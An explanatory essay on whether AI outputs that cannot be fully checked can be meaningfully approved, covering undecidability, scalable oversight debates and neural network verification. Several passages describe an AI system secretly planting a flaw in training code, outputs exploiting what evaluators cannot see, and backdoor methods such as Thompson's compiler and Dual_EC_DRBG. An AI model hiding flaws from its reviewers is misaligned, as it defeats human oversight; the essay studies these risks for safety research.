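# AI outputs that cannot be fully checked, and whether approving them is well defined

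## Generating an output, checking it and approving it

People who give work to an AI system usually have to judge the result. They read the essay or run the code, then accept it or return it. This makes sense if judging the work takes less effort than producing it. Most people assume it does, and for many tasks they are right. But AI systems can also produce outputs that are as hard to check as to make, and some that no general method can check, such as a program whose maker claims it has no hidden behaviour, or a trained model that may contain a planted flaw. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about the limits of checking. What it means to approve an output beyond those limits is less settled, and is partly a philosophical question.

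### Work that is easier to check than to do

People commonly assume that checking an output is easier than generating it, and sudoku fits this assumption well. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that solving a sudoku takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints. Checking a filled grid takes 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a quick comparison with the printed clues.

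The gap is much wider for factoring. Checking that 8,633 is 89 times 97 takes one multiplication. Finding those factors from 8,633 alone requires a search, and the simplest search, dividing by each prime in turn, reaches 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt. Extra digits lengthen the multiplication a little and the search enormously. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that gap.

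Jan Leike used the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation as a basis for supervising AI systems. He was working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, when he published *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in December 2022. The post gives the assumption as one of five reasons for optimism. If the assumption holds for alignment research, AI systems can do much of the research while people spend their time evaluating it.

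He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can judge their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. He also cites data from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and four reviews take about 12 hours together, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Agreement also does not show that the decisions were accurate, because both committees can miss the same error.

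Leike gave a more practical example in a talk two months later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). A person who reviews a large code base will miss subtle bugs. If a second AI system points to a line and supplies an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it. Leike uses the term "scalable oversight" for arrangements like this, in which AI systems help people evaluate AI outputs. He conceded that the second system might not find every problem in the code.

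*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on very hard mathematics problems, also provides some measured support. Three models solved problems and then graded the steps of their own solutions, with human annotators as the standard. Each model's grading agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than the model had got right when solving, with exceptions on only a few problems. However, if the grading score is plain agreement, a model that marked every step correct without checking would score exactly its own solving rate. The result is encouraging because it shows that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones, but it doesn't show that they caught most of the errors.

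Leike's January 2026 update, *Alignment is not solved*, is more optimistic than the original post and clearer about what that optimism depends on. People can still read and understand what current models produce, and many of today's methods rely on that. He writes that supervising models whose actions people no longer understand is still an unsolved problem.

### Where the assumption fails

Wei also gives exceptions, where checking an output is no easier than generating it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Inventing a diet takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Leike gives exceptions too. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled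 data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

How hard checking is relative to generating depends partly on how many acceptable answers a task has, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check other answers by comparing them with it, so checking is never much harder than generating. This method fails when there are many right answers, because an answer that differs from the checker's may still be right. The producer needs only one good answer and can choose an easy one, but the checker must be able to judge whichever answer is produced. Nearly all essays, programs and plans have many acceptable versions.

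### Terms for what a checker can do

An *evaluator* is whoever or whatever judges an output, such as a short program that checks sudoku grids or a teacher who marks a proof. *Approval* is the evaluator's verdict that the output is acceptable, such as the teacher's tick. The teacher's verdict today may differ from the one she would reach after unlimited study, so it matters which of the two "approval" refers to.

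A *certificate* is evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly and is short compared with the search it replaces. For example, the pair 89 and 97 is a certificate that 8,633 is not prime, because their product is 8,633.

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, sorts yes-or-no questions partly by their certificates. *NP* is the class of questions whose yes-answers have short certificates. One example is whether the variables in a given logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. A setting that works proves the yes. *coNP* is the class of questions whose no-answers have short certificates, such as whether a formula is true under every setting, where one setting that makes it false proves the no. The obvious way to prove a yes to that question is to try every setting, and a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 of them, about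 10^30. Some questions belong to both classes. For example, if the question is whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 50, the pair 89 and 97 proves the no, because 8,633 is their product, both are prime, and a number has only one prime factorisation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists it as an open question whether NP and coNP differ. Whether NP is larger than P is also open. P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows only polynomially (as the square or cube, say) with the length of the input. Most researchers expect both answers to be yes, and Leike cites the expected gap between P and NP as formal support for his principle. This support is narrower than it looks, because NP by definition contains only questions whose yes-answers are easy to check. The conjecture is that some of these questions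 are hard to solve, and we can't infer from it how many of the tasks people give to AI systems belong in NP.

A question about a class of objects is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly for every member of the class in finitely many steps. For example, "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable. If no such algorithm exists, the question is *undecidable*. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop running. A question is *intractable* if it is decidable but no known method keeps the computation practical as the object grows. As far as anyone knows, factoring whole numbers is intractable on ordinary computers. People can easily write down numbers of about 400 digits that no existing machine is likely to factor with any known method.

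A *refutable claim* is one that a single counterexample would disprove, though passing any finite number of tests may not prove it. An example is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would disprove the conjecture, which would remain unproven even after a trillion even numbers had passed the test.

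### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and every input. Anyone who runs a program that stops will see it stop if they wait long enough, but no amount of waiting will prove that a program never stops.

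The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) illustrates how hard it can be to show that a program never halts. Its example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For over three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether such a program would halt. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, which means the program runs for ever.

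Halting is also a case where checking is harder than generating, contrary to the common assumption. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

### One object and a method for every object

Turing's result rules out a method that works for all programs, but a particular program may still be checkable, and mathematicians did settle the question for the Fermat program. Any single yes-or-no question is technically decidable, because an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" will be correct, but the difficulty is knowing which.

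*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows how far case-by-case work can go. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed number of internal states, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that any machine of a given size takes before halting, when it starts on a blank tape. To solve it for five states and two symbols, the team had to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Since no universal method exists, they wrote many partial ones, called deciders, each suited to a family of machines that behave alike. The deciders could not settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. The answer is 47,176,870 steps, and the team proved it in Coq, software that checks formal proofs mechanically.

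The deciders in *Turing machines deciders, part I* (2025), from the same collaboration, can return UNKNOWN as well as HALT or NONHALT. An evaluator can similarly return *no verdict* instead of approving or rejecting an output. This lets it avoid mistakes on cases that its methods don't cover, but leaves those cases undecided.

Success with five states does not guarantee success with six. Blanchard and colleagues list six-state machines that nobody has shown to halt or to run forever, and which they believe to be mathematically hard. One machine with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and another with 748 states halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the 748-state machine runs forever, but no proof within ZF can show this. So a fixed set of proof methods can fail on a single object too, although stronger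 axioms might settle the question.

Much of the dispute about checking AI systems depends on this distinction. The fact that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe doesn't imply, as some people argue, that nobody can check the programs that AI systems write. An evaluator has particular programs to judge, and can reject any whose behaviour is unclear, for instance by requiring every loop to count down from a fixed number. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people will not be able to control advanced AI, accepts a version of this point in a comment beneath *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He says that developers can design a particular system to have the safety properties they want, and don't have to cope with an arbitrary one. But an evaluator who rejects every unclear program will reject some good ones. Success with the programs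 checked so far also doesn't amount to a general method, because the next program may need a proof nobody has.

### Hard cases that arise by chance and hard cases that somebody chooses

How much the lack of a general method matters depends on where the outputs come from. Complexity theorists usually measure a problem's difficulty by its worst case, which may be rare. No known method for deciding whether a logical formula can come out true is fast on every formula, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that known methods are fast on large groups of formulas that people care about. Hard cases were also rare among the five-state machines. Nobody designed these machines, and they include every machine of that size except redundant ones. Some behave very strangely, including one that settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, but only about one in fourteen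 million needed its own proof.

Those odds mean little once a maker picks the case. A random 2000-digit number has an even chance of being divisible by 2. Cook's number is about as long, but he chose the product of two 1000-digit primes so that it would be hard to factor. Similarly, an evaluator who errs on one output in fourteen million is very reliable when outputs are picked at random, but may be useless against a maker who knows which output that is.

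Leike's caveat to his own principle is that inputs an adversary constructs may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He notes that Go programs stronger than any human player still lose to simple exploits. He also describes a malicious AI system that writes training code and secretly manipulates the code's source of random numbers to plant a flaw in the resulting model. A reviewer who did not know the trick would approve the code. If running suspect code is too risky, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw, and he cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to other facts about what programs do.

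The maker doesn't need bad intentions for any of this. Developers train many AI systems on human judgements of their outputs, which favours whatever evaluators approve. This mostly improves the work when evaluators can see what matters, but an output with a flaw they can't see earns the same reward as a sound one, and more if it looks better.

Supervision of this kind treats an output as good when the evaluator approves it, and the approval is supposed to depend on some fact about the output, such as whether the code ever leaks data. What happens when the evaluator cannot find out that fact?

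## A program said to contain no hidden behaviour

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts invoices, and the system returns one with an assurance that the program does nothing else. The evaluator wants to know whether the program could ever do something harmful, such as delete the user's files. One deletion would disprove the assurance, but no general method can confirm it. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

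### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend only on its behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof for file deletion relies on the halting problem. Assume that somebody has written a checker that takes any program and correctly answers whether it would ever delete files. Now take any Turing machine M and any input w, and write a new program that ignores its own input and carries out two steps:

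1. Simulate M running on w.
2. Delete the user's files.

The simulation itself is harmless, because a Turing machine only reads and writes symbols on its own tape. The program reaches the second step, where it deletes the files, if and only if M halts on w. The checker needs only the program's text, so its answer would reveal whether M halts on w without anyone running the program. This would work for any M and w, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so the checker can't exist.

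The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour with a different second step. The University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem* lists two more undecidable questions, whether a program will ever print a 5 and whether it will ever execute line 26. Rice's theorem doesn't strictly cover the second, because its answer depends on how the program is written as well as on what it does. But the proof still works if the simulation comes before line 26.

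The proof of the general theorem starts with a program that runs forever on every input and so never outputs anything. If this silent program lacks the property in question, we pick a program Q that has it. If the silent program has the property, we pick a Q that lacks it. We then make the second step "run Q". The combined program behaves like Q if M halts on w, and like the silent program if M doesn't, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem.

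Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI models, which are also programs. They define a judge function that takes a model's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They call a model aligned if the judge returns true for every input. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned in this sense, even though the judge can evaluate any single output.

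### A program that tests Goldbach's conjecture

A program could check each even number, starting at 4, to see whether it is the sum of two primes, and delete the user's files if it finds one that isn't. A competent programmer could write this program in about twenty lines and understand every one of them. It would delete the files if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is.

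Testing doesn't help. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding a counterexample, so an evaluator who runs the program for a month will see nothing happen. The instruction to delete files is in plain view, so nobody has hidden it in the usual sense, but the evaluator can't tell whether the program will ever reach it.

A commenter on LWN (2011), a Linux news site, used the similar example of a program that stops when it finds an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors). The commenter doubted that the programs people write are nearly that complex, and thought it should be possible to prove useful things about them. In the commenter's view, the main obstacle is that programmers lack good ways to describe what they want to prove.

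### What the theorem leaves open

That comment is compatible with Rice's theorem, which, like Turing's result, leaves open what can be proved about particular programs. People sometimes draw stronger conclusions from such results, as in the title *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*. A reader replied that some formal proofs are impossible, but that software could still have many, perhaps all, of the security properties people want, and that proving software correct is easier than many other parts of AI alignment.

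The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily check whether a program contains a loop or an instruction to delete files. A program with no loops or recursion (code that calls itself) always halts if each of its instructions does, so an evaluator who accepts only such programs will never accept one that runs forever. Banning delete instructions is less reliable, because a program can assemble one while it runs. The ban would also exclude programs whose users want them to delete files.

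The theorem also doesn't prevent an evaluator from catching a program that misbehaves. The evaluator can run it for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. If any input makes the program delete files, this search will eventually find it. If none does, the search never ends, and the evaluator can never conclude from it that the program is harmless. *The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in computer security. An attacker needs only one example to show that a bug exists, while a defender wants to know whether all the bugs are gone, which Saghir thinks nobody can check. That is too pessimistic about individual programs, since a proof can sometimes rule out a whole class of bugs.

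### Finite machines

The question is decidable in principle for real computers because, unlike Turing machines, they have finite memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states, so a program that takes no further input must either halt within 2^n steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An evaluator could therefore run the program for 2^n steps and see whether it deletes anything. But with only 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary laptop has over 100 billion bits.

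Melo and colleagues suggest a practical limit of about 2^80 steps, which would take two weeks at 10^18 steps a second. They also write that checking one computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it. This is wrong about memory for the brute-force method, where the difficulty is time. The checker needs only a little over twice the memory of the machine it checks, because a counter of n bits is enough to tell when 2^n steps have passed.

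Occasionally, a program's finiteness does make a question practical to answer. A Goldbach program that stores its numbers in 64 bits, and stops when they no longer fit, can't get past about 1.8 × 10^19. Oliveira e Silva's team has already checked more than a fifth of that range. With 128 bits the limit rises to about 3.4 × 10^38, and nobody could search that far.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

The question becomes undecidable again if it covers finite machines of every size. The relevant result is Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them, such as "every object has another that comes after it". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations among them. A computer can test whether a statement is true in any one finite structure by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved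 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it is true in all finite structures.

His theorem also follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement describing a table that records a complete run. The first row shows the starting tape, each later row follows from the one above by the machine's rules, and the last row shows the machine halting. Some finite table fits this description if and only if the machine halts. So the statement "nothing fits this description" is true in all finite structures if and only if the machine runs forever. Each table is finite, but there is no general way to know in advance how big it must be.

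Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue against Melo and colleagues, who want developers to build AI systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could settle whether any one finite system is safe. But an AI system that rewrites its own code may turn into a different system, so Gumbau Mezquita argues that a useful guarantee has to cover every finite configuration, and that the theorem makes this impossible.

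Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It rules out a single algorithm that decides all statements, but a particular statement may still have a proof that covers every size. Programmers can prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length, for instance by showing that if it works for n items it also works for n + 1. If there is a largest machine that anyone will ever build, the configurations up to that size form a finite list, and the question becomes decidable, though still intractable in general. Gumbau Mezquita's separate argument about intractability concerns the worst cases and, as the preprint notes, doesn't imply that every safety property is hard to check.

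The preprint also concludes that developers can guarantee lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this doesn't follow either. For example, a program might print 0 and halt, and a rule for rewriting programs might add 2 to the output if it is even but make the program run for ever if it is odd. The program prints a new number after each rewrite, and it always halts because the number stays even. Gumbau Mezquita does prove that, for rules that can break a safety property, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next rewrite will preserve it. A developer who can choose the rule, or who refuses any rewrite that is hard to check, doesn't need such an algorithm.

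### Sending back whatever is unclear

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers, argued in the comments on Wentworth's short post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* about how much undecidability matters in practice. In the post, Wentworth says the belief that checking is easier than generating comes from problems in NP. He gives the halting problem as a counterexample, since it is trivial to write a program that halts, but no general method can check whether an arbitrary program does.

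Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human judgements, thought that people mostly get the belief from everyday life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought the halting example showed only that making something can be easier than judging a borderline case. If a customer wants a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, it is easy to make one of 12 inches. Judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and a careful account of what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, can tell the programmer to try again.

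Wentworth replied that the difficulty comes from the need for a verifier to work on every input, not really from borderline cases. An adversary can look for the inputs on which the verifier fails. Asking for another program is little help against someone who is trying to fool the customer as well as the verifier, because a customer who thinks the program is fine won't ask. He also thought that everyday experience is a biased sample, since people tend to outsource the work that is easiest to check. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence.

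Christiano answered that if including an error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that people who delegate work need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not near certainty. He conceded that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while the defender has to look everywhere. But a correctly reported flaw is usually easy to confirm, and AI systems can help to find flaws. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that was really hard even to confirm.

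On Rice's theorem, Christiano said he would write programs that obviously halt or obviously don't, and send back any program where he couldn't tell. He granted that a trick could make a program look obviously fine when it wasn't, but he expected that someone could point out the mistake and that he would then stop thinking it obvious.

Wentworth thought the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence, because if flaws existed that people can't recognise even with help, people would mostly fail to notice them. He suggested looking at obfuscated C code contests and at jury trials, where he thought one lawyer can point out a hole in the other's case that the average juror can't verify. Another reader objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons, such as unclear instructions from the court.

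Christiano answered that researchers can look for flaws that are possible to recognise but take an hour to confirm, or ten hours, or a hundred. They can also test claims about software by attacking it. If Alice reports a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still prove it exists by breaking into the system. This seems right for flaws that somebody finds, and it is the strongest part of his case.

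Fixing the flaws that are reported leaves the unreported ones in place. After Christiano had left the discussion, another commenter described a loop in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system looks again, and asked how this could ever justify believing that the code does exactly what its users want. The answer depends on how good the system is at finding flaws. Suppose one program in five has a serious flaw, and the system finds it nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw drops from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. That may be good enough for invoice software. But the calculation assumes that the system catches nine in ten of the flaws this program's maker would plant, and a maker who knows the system will plant the kind it misses.

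False alarms also take work to check. According to SRLabs, a security consultancy, automated systems now produce plausible reports of security flaws with little effort, and the software's maintainers have to check them. A maintainer can require a working attack with each report, like the one Alice provided, but will then miss some real flaws that are hard to exploit on demand.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this one. He believes that most of the goods in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known what to look for, and he expects that alignment research done by AI systems would usually disappoint in the same way. A commenter on the post gave a simpler reason why writing code can be easier than checking it. The writer can use only the parts of the language they understand well,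 while the checker has to understand whatever code they are given.

### Kosoy's point about proofs

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, objected to Wentworth's argument on different grounds. She pointed out that P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, and that a question may have many proof systems, or sets of rules for what counts as a proof that the answer is yes. Finding proofs may be easier than checking them in one system, but if people can choose the system, checking never has to be harder than finding.

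She supposes that some algorithm finds a proof whenever there is one and reports failure otherwise. She then defines a new proof system in which every proof is a blank page, and checking a proof means running that algorithm to see whether it succeeds. Checking in the new system takes no more work than finding a proof did in the old one. This is trivial, as she says, but the interesting conjecture is that some questions have a proof system in which checking is tractable, although finding proofs is intractable in every system.

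Kosoy is right about P and NP, but Wentworth's example involves a different task. She compares finding a proof with checking one, for a question somebody has already posed, while Wentworth compares making a program with finding out something about it. An evaluator who receives a program without a proof gets no help from the blank-page system, because running the algorithm means doing all the work of finding a proof. For halting, no such algorithm exists, since it would have to report failure on every program that runs for ever.

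Her argument does suggest a better way to delegate, which another commenter spelled out. The evaluator can ask for a proof along with the program, and send both back if the proof is too hard to check. Proof-carrying code, in which the maker supplies a machine-checkable proof, works this way.

### Flaws in plain sight

In the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, entrants write a C program that looks innocent and passes inspection but secretly does some specified harm. Christiano looked at some entries and reported that laypeople could recognise the flaws fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

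In 2008 the task was to write a program that blacks out part of an image but lets someone later recover what was there. John Meacham won with a very simple program. It works on a format that stores each pixel's brightness as ordinary digits, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and it replaces every digit in the chosen area with a 0. A white pixel becomes 000 and a black one stays 0. Any image viewer shows both as black, but the number of digits still reveals which pixels were bright, which is enough to read dark text on a white page. Many reviewers would approve this program, but it takes only a few sentences to explain what is wrong with it.

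This supports Christiano's claim that people can easily confirm such flaws, but the contest could hardly have produced a counterexample. Its judges have to understand a trick before they can give it a prize, and the entries are short programs by human authors. So the results are weak evidence about what a very capable AI system could hide in a large code base.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a better candidate for the example Christiano wanted. It is a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2006 with the support of the National Security Agency (NSA). Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can break the encryption. The method relies on two fixed constants. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that makes the output predictable.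 Other experts could follow their argument, but couldn't tell whether anyone had the secret number, because computing it from the constants is intractable. NIST didn't advise against using the method until 2013, after press reports based on leaked NSA documents.

Anyone with the secret number could have proved the flaw existed in moments by predicting the output. So a flaw that is nearly impossible for others to confirm may be easy to confirm for those who planted it. Christiano's rule would still have worked here, because a cautious evaluator would have sent back a method with unexplained constants. Similar tricks are possible in the weights of a trained model, where hardly any of the numbers are explained.

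### Thompson's compiler

Evaluators can also go wrong by examining the wrong object. A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into the machine code a computer runs. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that machine code can contain hidden behaviour even when its source code doesn't.

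He first altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he made a second alteration that caused the compiler to add both alterations whenever it translated a compiler. He then translated the altered source code once, installed the resulting compiler, and restored the original source code.

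After that, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean. But using the installed compiler to compile the compiler's clean source code produced another altered compiler, which would again add the secret password to the login program. Even a perfect reader of source code would have approved both programs, and the installed system would still have let Thompson in.

Thompson's trick doesn't refute Christiano's claim that correct reports are easy to confirm, since anyone who knew the password could check by typing it in. But it shows that an evaluator's approval applies only to the object they examined. As a partial remedy, David A. Wheeler worked out in the 2000s how to test a compiler using a second, independent one. The evaluator compiles the first compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the first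 compiler has no hidden behaviour, the final machine code should match the first compiler's, bit for bit. The test works only if compiling the same code always gives the same result and the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

### Building from parts with known properties

Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build AI systems that have the desired property from the start, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models. The developer begins with a few components that provably have the property and combines them only in ways that provably preserve it. This can produce an unlimited number of systems with the property without anyone having to check an arbitrary one. Many websites do something similar with formatted text. A stranger's HTML, the language of web pages, may be harmless, but this is hard to verify, so the websites let users format text with a simple notation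 such as Markdown instead.

Melo and colleagues' main example is whether a program halts. Each layer of a simple neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. That guarantee disappears when developers put the network in a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it might never produce. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop. Melo and colleagues would force such systems to stop after a set number of steps, in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, that human specialists could examine one by one.

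To guarantee acceptable outputs as well, they propose a filter. The judge function checks each output as the system runs, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge is known to accept. For example, if a model estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat as 1.3, a filter can return 1 instead.

These guarantees make the system slower, because the judge has to run every time, and the substitutes can make it less accurate. A system that has to stop after a set number of steps can't finish a task that needs more. Developers also can't build everything this way, because programs that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, one program may read the user's address book and another may post text on a website, and together they can publish the address book.

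The filter also depends on having a good judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining one the main practical difficulty. Checking that a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy. But if the output is a program, the judge has to determine what an arbitrary program would do, and Rice's theorem rules out a judge that is always right about that. A judge that never accepts a harmful program will have to reject some harmless ones, as Christiano would. According to a University of Cambridge lecture, a formal proof guarantees only that the code matches its specification, and some properties, such as security against unknown attacks, are difficult or impossible to formalise.

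Melo and colleagues also overstate what halting guarantees. They write that if developers ensure that a system halts, its other properties become decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed maximum length, as in their example of a neural network, because an evaluator could in principle try them all, but it is false if inputs can be any length. Given a Turing machine M and an input w, as before, one can write a program that accepts any whole number n, simulates M on w for n steps, and deletes the user's files if M has halted by then. Otherwise it stops without deleting anything. This program halts on every input, but there is an input that makes it delete the files if and only if M halts on w.

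## A claim that no bad input exists

No general method can determine whether programs like that last one have a harmful input, because their inputs can be any length. If a program or neural network always finishes and its inputs have a fixed length, it is decidable whether any of them causes harm. The remaining problem is how much computation the check requires.

An *absence claim* is a claim that no case of some kind exists, such as "no input makes this network give a forbidden output". A single bad input refutes this claim, because anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. Showing that the claim is true is usually much harder.

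### Short certificates

A bad input is a certificate that the network is unsafe. It is short and quick to check, even if it took a long time to find. So the question "Is this network safe?" belongs to coNP.

Some absence claims also have short certificates of their truth. An unbroken wall between the entrance and exit of a maze proves that no path connects them. But no known type of short certificate works for every true claim that a network or formula has no bad input. Whether one exists is the open question of whether NP equals coNP.

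If the two classes are equal, every true claim of this kind has a proof whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the object, although the proof may be hard to find. If they differ, as most researchers expect, some true claims have no short proof in any system whose proofs are quick to check. Kosoy's argument relies on choosing the proof system, which in that case would help with some claims but not all. This limit applies to written proofs, and a checker who can question the maker has other options.

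### Turning a formula into a network

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, then adds up the results and a constant. A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) then outputs the sum s if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is written max(0, s).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn logical formulas into networks of such units. Take the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (A or not B or not C), and write 1 for true and 0 for false. Each bracket becomes a small calculation with one ReLU:

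- y1 = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
- y2 = 1 − max(0, a + c − b − 1)
- y3 = 1 − max(0, b + c − a − 1)

All three have the form 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the bracket's three terms and "not A" counts as 1 − a. If at least one term is true, s is at least 1 and the result is 1. If all three terms are false, the result is 0. Without the ReLU, a bracket with two true terms would count as 2 and could make up for a false bracket elsewhere.

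The network outputs y1 + y2 + y3, and the forbidden output is 3. The input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 makes the second bracket false, so the output is 2. The input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 makes every bracket true, so the output is 3. An input is therefore bad exactly when it makes the formula true.

Each of the three brackets is false for a different one of the eight settings, which leaves five bad inputs. Suppose we add five more brackets, each false for a different one of these five. Every setting now makes exactly one of the eight brackets false, so the output is always 7. The claim that no input gives 8 is then true, and an evaluator can prove it with eight runs, one for each setting. Each extra variable doubles the number of runs.

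This translation works for any formula made of three-term brackets, and the network is not much larger than the formula. A fast general method for finding bad inputs would therefore quickly determine whether such a formula can be made true. That problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

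Ordinary networks also accept numbers other than 0 and 1, which breaks the encoding. If all three inputs are ½, every term equals ½, with or without a "not". Each bracket then adds up to 1½, so its result is 1. The eight-bracket network therefore outputs the forbidden 8, even though no setting makes the formula true.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with extra units. For each input x, these compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number, and a bad input counts only if the result is between 0 and ε. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out that this doesn't force x to be within ε of 0 or 1, although Katz and colleagues claimed it does. When x is ½, for instance, both terms are 0 and the input passes.

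Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The forbidden output now requires a 0 from each of these checks as well as an 8 from the brackets. Real-valued inputs make the proof more delicate, but the problem is still as hard.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the bad input itself as the certificate, but a real number can have endless digits, so it isn't obvious that a bad input with a short description exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on (passing on their sum) and which are off (giving 0). With the list fixed, everything the network computes is linear, and so are the inequalities that define the forbidden outputs. Computers can solve systems of linear inequalities in polynomial time, and a system with rational coefficients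 that has a solution also has one with a short description.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a bad input is NP-complete. Deciding whether it is safe, meaning that it has no bad input, is the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is coNP-complete.

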